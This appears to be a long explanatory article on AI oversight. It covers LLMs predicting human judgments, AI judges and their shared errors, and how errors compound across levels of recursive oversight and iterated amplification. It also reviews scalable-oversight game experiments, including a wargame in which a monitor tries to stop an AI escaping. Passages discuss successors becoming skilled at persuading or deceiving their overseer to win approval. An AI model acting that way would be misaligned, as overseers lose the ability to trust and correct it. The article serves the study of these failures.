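GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the participants' average ratings by 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the average than at least 96 per cent of participants. For everyday norms in the United States, a model therefore predicts the population's average judgment better than a typical member's own opinion does.

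The comparison favours the models because they estimated the average, while the participants gave their own views. Someone who doesn't mind belching on a bus may still know that other passengers do. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared norm as they see it. They accept that a better test would also have people guess the average.

The models still made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly, though it is a fairly considerate way to talk there.

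Models can also predict how a message will change people's opinions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the published version that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions often identified which of two messages would work better, but not the size of the difference. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

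Models predict effects less accurately when those effects depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that changes with another condition, as when a message persuades young people but not old people.

Models can sometimes predict a population's answers to new questions with little error. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the prediction to match the survey. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 3.3 per cent after seeing a few examples, and a small model built for the purpose was off by 4.7 per cent. Much simpler methods also had small errors. On a separate set of held-out questions, the small model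 was off by 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent when the national figure was used as the prediction.

### Groups that look too much alike

Models' success at predicting the average American's judgments doesn't extend to the rest of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies.

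All four models made societies look too similar. Their estimates had only 43 to 49 per cent of the real spread between societies. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. These two errors compound. GPT-5 had 49 per cent of the real spread and a correlation of 0.27, so if those averages held for a particular scenario, a real difference of one point between two societies would appear in its estimates as about 0.13 points (0.49 × 0.27).

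The models predicted judgments of kissing and flirting better than judgments of ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on kissing and flirting. Prompts in local languages helped a little, but no model predicted the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when prompted in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

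Errors were larger for less developed societies, but much of that difference disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how unusual a society's ratings were and how widely they varied from one scenario to another. A model that leans towards the general pattern is less accurate for a society whose norms differ from those elsewhere.

Within one country, differences in accuracy between groups can be harder to interpret. In Park's study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts alone, and 5.2 points with interviews and survey answers. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently people repeated their answers on a retest, so the remaining gap may reflect that difference. Gaps by race were smaller, between 1.8 and 3.6 points, but the gap was wider with the interview alone than with demographic facts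 alone. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts of experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

When a model's simulated answers vary too little, they can hide a minority even if the model is right about the majority. In the earlier example of users split 70 to 30 between blunt and gentle answers, a model that simulates 100 users and returns "blunt" every time correctly identifies the majority preference but misses the 30 users who prefer gentle answers. Park and colleagues found that answers simulated from demographic facts had 70 per cent of the spread of real answers, and that using interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 per cent.

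Ordinary assistant training may make this worse. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark, Psych-201, on which training a text predictor to be a chat assistant consistently made it match human behaviour less closely. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that every model it tested gave less varied answers than people did about how observers react when someone breaks a social norm. The models also expected more punishment and intervention than people did. An overseer with that bias would tend to be consistently too severe.

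### Errors that averaging removes

Averaging many judgments reduces random error but not bias. For an average of n independent judgments,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

The averages of Peng's digital twins differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers varied. Suppose that this is all bias and that individual answers, from twins and people alike, also vary randomly by one standard deviation. The typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, would then be:

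| Number of answers averaged | Error with twins | Error with randomly chosen people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Averaging more than a hundred twins barely improves accuracy. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average from all their twins was about as accurate as the average from ten people. However, developers can measure the twins' bias by comparing their answers with human labels, then subtract it.

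### AI judges and human raters

Most AI overseers grade outputs and do not simulate particular people. Researchers compare their grades with human grades using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.8.

With concrete criteria, AI judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items, each with three human annotations, and found an average kappa of 0.80 between human raters. GPT-4.5 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.77, both within the range the study counts as human-like. In a small test in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether a response broke a specified rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time,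 compared with 88.9 per cent agreement between people.

Agreement can be far lower when the criteria are more subjective. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with the average scores of three human raters who did not know which model had helped produce each piece of work. The correlation was 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms. Human raters may also disagree with one another on such tasks, which would limit how closely any judge can match their average.

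AI judges can be more useful for comparing whole systems than for grading single answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and AI judges rate 300 samples of model behaviour. On single samples, the correlation between human and AI ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model, so part of the disagreement was random.

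A judge that gives the same score every time may be repeating a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

### When several judges make the same mistake

Developers often combine several AI judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose five judges each choose correctly between two answers 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when three, four or all five are right:

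10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time always err together, their majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time. Their unanimity is even more misleading, because they agree on every question and are wrong on a fifth of them, whereas five independent judges of the same accuracy are right 99.9 per cent of the time when they all agree.

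Real panels fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, and on 51 items all nine were wrong.

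Kohli converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with average correlation ρ, the number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators on the same data also shared errors, but far fewer, and their figure was 5.8.

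The errors of newer, more accurate models aren't necessarily more independent of each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three versions of Google's Gemini did.

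A correlation of 0.56 could remove more than half of the accuracy gain from having five judges in the earlier panel instead of one. Suppose the judges all vote the same way on 56 per cent of questions and independently on the rest. The majority would then be right about 86 per cent of the time (0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 94), compared with 80 per cent for a single judge and 94 per cent for five independent judges. Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation would give different results.

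Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open models, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

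Nobody has established why strong models err alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning to see whether that would make their errors more similar, but the correlation fell slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors in collections of 349 and 71 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

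The task format can also affect how often models make the same errors. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), when two strong models had to choose a candidate and both were wrong, they made the same wrong choice more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When models could decline to choose, their errors coincided less often than chance would predict. Letting judges abstain may be an easy way to make a panel more independent, though one hiring task is weak evidence.

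### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort grading, because a judge with the same mistaken belief as the system it grades will mark the system's mistake as correct. Earlier studies had found that models prefer their own outputs, and many evaluators responded by using a different model as judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this is enough.

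Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that didn't rise simply because models were accurate, since two good models often agree just by being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91 per cent, it is halfway between 82 per cent and complete overlap, which gives a score of 0.5. Their proposed measure, CAPA, refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that each model assigns to the options.

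Nine judges then graded 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. This reversed their order on the multiple-choice version, where the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Judges also favoured unrelated models that made errors similar to their own. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge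 gave it.

These results are correlations, since nobody can yet make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities. They also come from questions with right answers, and a judge might behave differently on matters of taste. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore become less effective at reducing this favouritism as models improve.

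## How errors add up from one level of oversight to the next

AI judges often share mistakes and favour models that resemble them. In recursive oversight, these mistakes can also pass from one level to the next, because each level learns partly from the previous level's verdicts. Three toy models show how the mistakes may change along the way. In the first, each level copies yes-or-no verdicts and sometimes gets one wrong. In the second, each level shifts a score slightly. In the third, each level also corrects part of the error it inherits. The numbers below are only illustrative.

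### Copied verdicts

Suppose a person rules on whether each of many answers is acceptable. A model learns to reproduce her rulings but reverses each one with probability e. A second model learns from the first and reverses the same proportion, independently, and so on up the chain. After k levels, the share of verdicts that match the person's is

agreement = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)^k)

With e = 0.05, the first level agrees with her 95 per cent of the time. At the second level, a verdict matches hers if neither model reversed it or if both did, which gives 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent. Agreement falls to about 80 per cent after five levels, 67 per cent after ten and 56 per cent after twenty, approaching the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

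Each level still agrees with the one directly before it 95 per cent of the time. A developer who compares only neighbouring levels would see the same reassuring figure at level ten as at level one.

Two reversals can cancel out in a yes-or-no verdict, but they rarely do in a long piece of work where each step builds on the last. For such work, Li and colleagues calculate that if each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then all L steps are correct with probability at least p^L. With p = 0.95, this minimum is about 60 per cent after ten steps, 51 per cent after thirteen and 49 per cent after fourteen. A developer who wants at least an even chance of no errors between checks should therefore bring in an outside check every thirteen steps.

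Reversals may also be more common in one direction. Suppose each level turns 6 per cent of "acceptable" verdicts into "unacceptable" and 2 per cent of "unacceptable" ones into "acceptable". As levels are added, the share of answers accepted approaches 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 25 per cent, however many the person accepted. If she had accepted 60 per cent, the tenth level would accept about 40 per cent.

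### Bias and random error in scores

Overseers often give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose each level adds a constant bias, b, to the score it inherits, along with a random error of typical size s. The biases add up to kb after k levels. The random errors partly cancel, so only their variances add up. The result is

mean squared error = k²b² + ks²

With b = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the random error at a single level is three times the bias, but over enough levels the total bias exceeds the total random error.

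| Levels | Error from bias | Random error | Total | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 53% |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 5.80 | 69% |

As with digital twins, averaging more AI labels would reduce only the random part of the error. With a hundred independent judgments per level, the random part after ten levels would fall from 0.90 to 0.009, but the part due to bias would still be 1.00.

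The formula assumes that random errors at different levels are independent, but models that share mistakes break that assumption. If successive levels' errors on the same answer had a correlation of 0.5, the random part after ten levels would be 4.95 instead of 0.90. An error that looks random across many answers then behaves much like a bias, because each level repeats it on the same answer.

### Correcting or enlarging inherited errors

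Now suppose each level removes a share c of the error it inherits before adding its own bias:

new error = (1 − c) × inherited error + b

Correction keeps error from growing without limit. The error levels off at b/c, where each level removes as much as it adds. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, it settles at 0.5. After ten levels it is about 0.45, compared with 1.0 in a chain without correction. Even with weaker correction, c = 0.05, it settles at 2.0. The variance of random error also levels off, at s² / (c(2 − c)), which is 0.25 for s = 0.3 and c = 0.2.

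A level can correct a score only if it has a standard to correct it towards. If it pulls scores towards an earlier model's standard, and that standard is 0.3 too high, an upward bias that would have settled at 0.5 above people's judgment will settle at 0.8 above it.

A level can also enlarge the error it inherits, which makes c negative. Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes a model that cleans up the training data for its successor by removing "factually implausible" texts. If the model is slightly prejudiced against some group, it will remove more of the favourable texts about that group than the hostile ones. The successor learns from the remaining texts, becomes more prejudiced and filters the next model's data more harshly. If each level enlarges the inherited error by 20 per cent and adds 0.1 of its own, the error reaches about 2.6 after ten levels.

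Repeated selection has the same effect on style and opinion. Suppose half of a model's answers are in one style, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of that style by 1.1. That style will make up 72 per cent of answers after ten rounds and 87 per cent after twenty. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses repeated selection by people with different preferences, and finds that small differences in those preferences can change how a system develops in the long run. The analysis assumes that preferences stay fixed.

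A biased judge can cause this kind of growth even if it is fixed, and learning from its own choices can make the growth worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers who revise an evaluator using outputs it has already selected may reinforce its blind spots in every round.

### What later levels can know about people

Whether a level can correct anything depends on where its information comes from. A theorem called the data processing inequality sets the limit. In plain words, nobody can learn more about an original from a copy than the copy contains, however cleverly they study it. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

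I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. X could be what people want, Y the first model's verdicts, and Z the verdicts of a second model that learned only from the first model.

In the chain of copied verdicts, information disappears faster than agreement. Suppose the person accepts half of all answers, so each of her verdicts carries one bit of information. If each level reverses 5 per cent of the verdicts it copies, a first-level verdict carries 0.71 bits about hers, a fifth-level verdict 0.27 and a tenth-level verdict 0.09. The tenth-level verdict still matches hers two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin flip.

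The theorem limits a chain this way only if later levels get human information solely through earlier ones. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a loop "information-closed", meaning that it receives no fresh human data, no feedback from its surroundings and no verdict from a fixed, independent checker. The paper describes a judge model trained to decide whether answers met requirements such as being concise. The judge's quality collapsed over repeated rounds of training, but its critiques looked plausible in every round, so nothing inside the loop revealed the decline.

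Most real overseers also learn from large amounts of text that people wrote, so they are not in a closed loop. The information in everything they read, including the original texts, limits what they can learn about people. A later level can therefore know more about people than an earlier one did. For example, the first model might read a million customer service complaints and take sarcastic praise literally, while a stronger successor could read the same complaints and recognise the sarcasm. This is consistent with the theorem because, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains, extra computation can't add information to the evidence, but it can extract more of what is already there.

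Access to the original texts is not enough if training rewards a model for agreeing with its predecessor. A successor that recognises the sarcasm but is trained to reproduce the first model's ratings will learn to ignore the sarcasm. The original texts may also become harder to distinguish from model-written text, as when one Claude model's output ended up in the next one's training data.

The original human feedback doesn't contain everything that people want either. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) divides this feedback into two steps, from values to judgments and from judgments to the signals that people give, such as ratings. Since each step can lose information, the paper derives a minimum error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Levels of oversight that rely on the same ratings will have the same gaps, so none can correct them for the others.

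### Learners who learn from each other

A closed chain loses information about people, and research on language suggests that its verdicts then come to reflect the learners' own assumptions. Children learn to speak from people who learned the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of idealised learners. Every learner starts with the same prior, which gives a probability for each possible language. She hears some sentences from the previous learner, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, along the chain, the probability of a learner speaking a given language converges on that language's prior probability, so the first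 speaker's language eventually makes no difference.

This happens because the first speaker's sentences enter the chain only once, but the prior affects every learner. The theorem requires that the chain can move from any possible language to any other. If learners always transmitted their language perfectly, the first language would survive.

The result is easy to reproduce with preferences. Suppose users prefer blunt answers, but each model begins with an 80 per cent prior that they prefer gentle ones. Each level sees one verdict, which reflects the previous level's view 90 per cent of the time. After a verdict in favour of bluntness, the probability that users prefer blunt answers is

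(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

A verdict in favour of gentleness lowers the probability that users prefer bluntness to about 0.03. Because one verdict in ten is misleading, 63 per cent of the time the first model concludes that users prefer bluntness. The figure falls to 43 per cent at the second level, 32 per cent at the third and 23 per cent at the fifth, and then approaches the prior of 20 per cent. With more verdicts per level, it would fall more slowly but still approach 20 per cent.

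The outcome is different if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. In the same example, each model would believe the one verdict it saw. The chain would then behave as in the first model of copied verdicts, with e = 0.1, and end with either answer equally likely. But with a prior of 95 per cent for gentleness, a single verdict for bluntness would never outweigh the prior, so every model would choose gentleness. Griffiths and Kalish found that for such learners, the result depends on both the prior and the amount of information that passes between generations.

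People behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, describes an experiment in which each participant learned how one quantity depends on another and passed on what they had learned to the next. The chains converged on the participants' prior assumptions. This can also happen quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a result for a simple model with n possible languages, in which learners who each receive a fixed amount of training stop learning anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds. For a million languages, that product is about 36, not counting an unknown constant factor.

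It is less certain that language models follow the same rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to reveal models' prior assumptions, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that convergence on the prior depends on learners choosing at random, and that language models may choose deterministically.

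If AI overseers do behave like these learners, a closed chain would drift towards the models' prior assumptions, such as American norms or harsher punishment than people favour, regardless of where it started. When learners can also observe the world their language describes, their languages reflect that world as well as their priors. For an AI overseer, the equivalent is direct evidence about the people it serves.

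### The dispute over iterated amplification

These models help explain a disagreement about iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents this method as a way to build a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

Errors add up when solutions are combined. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerously wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and a person needs ten answers to reach a decision. If any bad answer spoils the decision, she fails 9.6 per cent of the time. A new assistant that imitates this process has the same 9.6 per cent failure rate, so a person who combines ten of its answers fails 63 per cent of the time.

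Paul Christiano anticipated this problem and proposed reliability amplification in 2016. Three copies of an assistant discuss a question, each suggests an answer, and they vote on which suggestions are acceptable. If two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. That reduces a failure rate of 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The person can then combine ten answers and fail only 0.3 per cent of the time, or less than 0.03 per cent after another round. With these numbers, failures shrink from level to level if the assistant's initial failure rate is below about 3.5 per cent, and grow if it is higher.

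The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in circuits made of unreliable parts, where the vote itself can go wrong. Schulman (2003) restates his finding that if a three-way majority vote malfunctions at least one time in six, its result is less reliable than the inputs. If the inputs are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a vote that malfunctions 2 per cent of the time reduces errors to 4.7 per cent, but one that malfunctions 20 per cent of the time raises them to 22 per cent.

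AI assistants have a harder task than circuits, because a question may have many good answers. Christiano considered a case with 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that choose good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. He also assumed that the copies have similar abilities, since a much more capable bad copy could mislead the others.

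Voting works best against failures that happen by chance. Christiano's example in *universality and security amplification* is a person who feels an irresistible destructive urge on one day in a million. A group of copies of that person might be safe on all but one day in a billion, because the urge would rarely strike several copies at once. Voting can make failure more likely when the same situation provokes the urge in every copy. If a particular question leads each copy to fail 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time.

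#### Hidden errors and lost information

Critics of amplification focus on failures that all the copies share. One objection applies even if voting works and the human overseer makes no mistakes. Voting removes the errors that a good assistant can recognise, but a hidden error is in every copy and passes the vote. The next assistant then learns from thousands of answers that contain that error in different forms.

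The same objection explains where hidden errors would come from. An assistant that learns by imitation sees what a person did, but not the memories behind her decision. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example rejects a pump because she remembers an accident at another plant. The assistant doesn't know about the accident, so it may conclude that she distrusts the manufacturer. It then passes this mistaken rule on to its successor, which loses more information in the same way.

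Christiano considers this a general difficulty of learning from people, not one specific to amplification. The critics reply that a human apprentice can ask the engineer why she rejected the pump, whereas a system that only imitates her cannot. Both points seem right. If assistants could question her, amplification would lose less information, but she would have to spend more time answering.

Christiano's case for voting assumes independent reversals, as in the model of copied verdicts. The critics assume errors that add up, as in the model of scores, or multiply, as when c is negative. They compare the whole process to a random walk with very small steps, which is the model of scores with no bias. In that case, a typical error of 0.3 per level grows only to 0.95 after ten levels and 3.0 after a hundred. The danger is much greater if the errors point the same way. There is some reason to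 expect that, since the person's unspoken reasons are missing at every level, but the critics do not show how large the effect would be.

#### A destination for the chain

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong doubts that a chain of assistants can "preserve alignment" at all. He argues that systems are usually aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, may serve its user well only because it can't send messages. So an assistant's safety on its own tasks doesn't show that its successor will be safe on harder tasks with more options.

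An error can therefore be harmless for several levels before it matters. For instance, if an AI system starts by using one watt of power and each upgrade uses ten times as much, nobody will mind at first, but the tenth upgrade will need ten gigawatts.

Armstrong's other objection is that, at high levels, the person in the loop relies on assistants to summarise information and predict the results of her choices, so their phrasing can determine what she decides. A shared bias is enough to cause this, even if the assistants don't conspire. Selection can add to this effect if she stops searching as soon as she sees a plan she likes, because each new assistant then learns from the answers that won her approval fastest. After a few levels, the assistants may have become very good at persuading her, and the tools she would use to notice this would be affected too.

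The persuasion argument relies on the assumption that each level enlarges the inherited error. Armstrong objects more generally that amplification is a random walk guided by imperfect local tests. In the terms used here, he thinks c is zero or negative, because nobody has clearly defined what the chain should correct towards.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

Christiano believes that each level can correct some of the error it inherits. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that a system that only pursued a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible system that started with the same distorted picture would aim for successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, because she would like the picture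 to improve.

If this is right, developers only have to specify human values closely enough for the system to help with the rest. Christiano calls this range of adequate starting points a "broad basin of attraction". He contrasts walking along a balance beam, where a small slip leads to a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path.

This is the model with positive c, but the basin must also be wide enough for correction to work. Christiano says that correction works unless drift becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, error would settle at 0.5. If corrigibility broke down at an error of 0.4, the chain would pass that threshold at the eighth level and never settle. The argument therefore holds only if b/c is smaller than the width of the basin, which no one has estimated for a real system.

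Christiano describes his reasoning as "not at all formal" and accepts that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it isn't adequate protection by itself. In 2018, his *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His list of possible fatal flaws included errors that amplification makes worse and corrigibility that it fails to preserve. The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for arguments about how hard it is to learn corrigibility from small pieces of work. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agreed that difficulties raised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were legitimate, but thought alternative approaches faced many of them too.

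Eric Langlois, another prizewinner, argued that the alignment error grows with the improvement in capability. If so, taking more, smaller steps would not change the total bias in a chain without correction. Ten steps with a bias of 0.1 and twenty with a bias of 0.05 both give 1.0. But smaller steps would help a chain that corrects itself. If c stays at 0.2 for each step, halving the bias per step lowers the final error from 0.5 to 0.25. More steps add risk, however, if any one of them can destroy corrigibility outright. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving corrigibility, a chain has about a 90 per cent chance of staying corrigible through a hundred steps but only a 37 per cent chance through a thousand.

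A single value of c is also too simple, because models detect some errors better than others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judged improved answers to questions where an earlier answer was flawed. It preferred the answer improved with user feedback 87.7 per cent of the time when it could repair the flaw without help, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it could repair the flaw only with that feedback. The second figure is still above chance, so this is evidence that correction is weaker for such flaws but not absent.

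A few kinds of error can dominate the final result if later levels correct them only weakly. Suppose each level adds a bias of 0.05 that later levels can easily see and another 0.05 that they mostly can't. If each level removes half of the visible error it inherits, that error settles at 0.1. If it removes only 2 per cent of the hidden error, that error settles at 2.5, or 96 per cent of the total. So even if Christiano is right that systems correct most kinds of mistakes, his critics could still be right about the final outcome.

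A related argument for optimism applies to a system that aims at human values but has only a rough model of them. It would have reason to give its successor a more accurate model, because that would serve those values better. A system that aims at human approval would have reason to make its successor better at winning approval, by deception if necessary. The same improvement in ability would shrink the error in the first case (positive c) and enlarge it in the second (negative c).

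The argument depends on what training has taught the system to aim at, and the ratings are consistent with aiming at either human values or the ratings themselves. Developers would need data good enough for the system to use human values as its guide to the ratings, but not so detailed that it learns to model the rating process directly. Advocates of this view concede that such data may not exist. A system that did aim at human values would also need relevant evidence about people that its predecessor lacked or had misread in order to build a more accurate model.

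## What experiments on repeated AI supervision have found

The toy chains used invented error rates. Experiments can replace some of these rates with measured ones, though most experiments test only one link of a chain or use a model in place of people. The best-known estimate for a whole chain comes from games between language models.

### Overseers in games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify one hidden enemy. In debate, a judge reads two models' arguments for opposite answers and picks a side. In a code game, the overseer inspects a program for hidden faults. In a wargame, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while another model narrates events and decides the outcome.

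The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of games. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The lines predict how well an overseer of one ability would do against an opponent of another.

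They used these predictions to study recursive oversight, which they call nested oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each game easier for the overseer but adds more points where oversight can fail.

Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, and extra ability helps both sides equally. Suppose also that the system to be overseen is 400 points more able than the first overseer.

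| Number of steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here because of the 400-point advantage. Without it, a single step would succeed 9 per cent of the time and two steps 6 per cent, so adding an intermediate overseer would lower the success rate.

For the real games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting success rate. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success at 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the code game and 9.4 per cent for the wargame. Success rates were lower at larger gaps. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from a judge choosing sides at random.

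The models played only single steps. The figures for nested oversight come from multiplying predicted win rates, which assumes that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could either compound errors or reduce them. They also prompted ordinary models to play the opponents, and a system trained to resist oversight might behave differently.

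Winning these games doesn't require knowing what people want. The debates used questions with known answers, and a program in the code game either misbehaved on a chosen test or didn't. An overseer could win all four games while being wrong about whether patients want to hear bad news plainly, and knowing exactly what patients want wouldn't guarantee it a win in any of them. The success rates measure how well an overseer can enforce a standard. If the first overseer's standard is mistaken, the chain still counts as a success in the calculation.

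### Four rounds of training with new labels

Other researchers have kept the judge fixed and tested whether repeated training stays faithful to that judge. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while they trained their simulated robots. Anthropic later did the same for a language model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating its reward models and assistants about once a week with fresh human feedback. The reward models were unreliable for the highest-scoring answers because they had been trained on few such answers, and the newest assistants could supply more.

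Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how such updating affects overoptimisation. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, chose the better answer in each pair. This "gold" model stood in for people. The researchers trained a far smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, on the gold model's choices, then trained the language model to get high scores from the smaller one. They repeated almost every version of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

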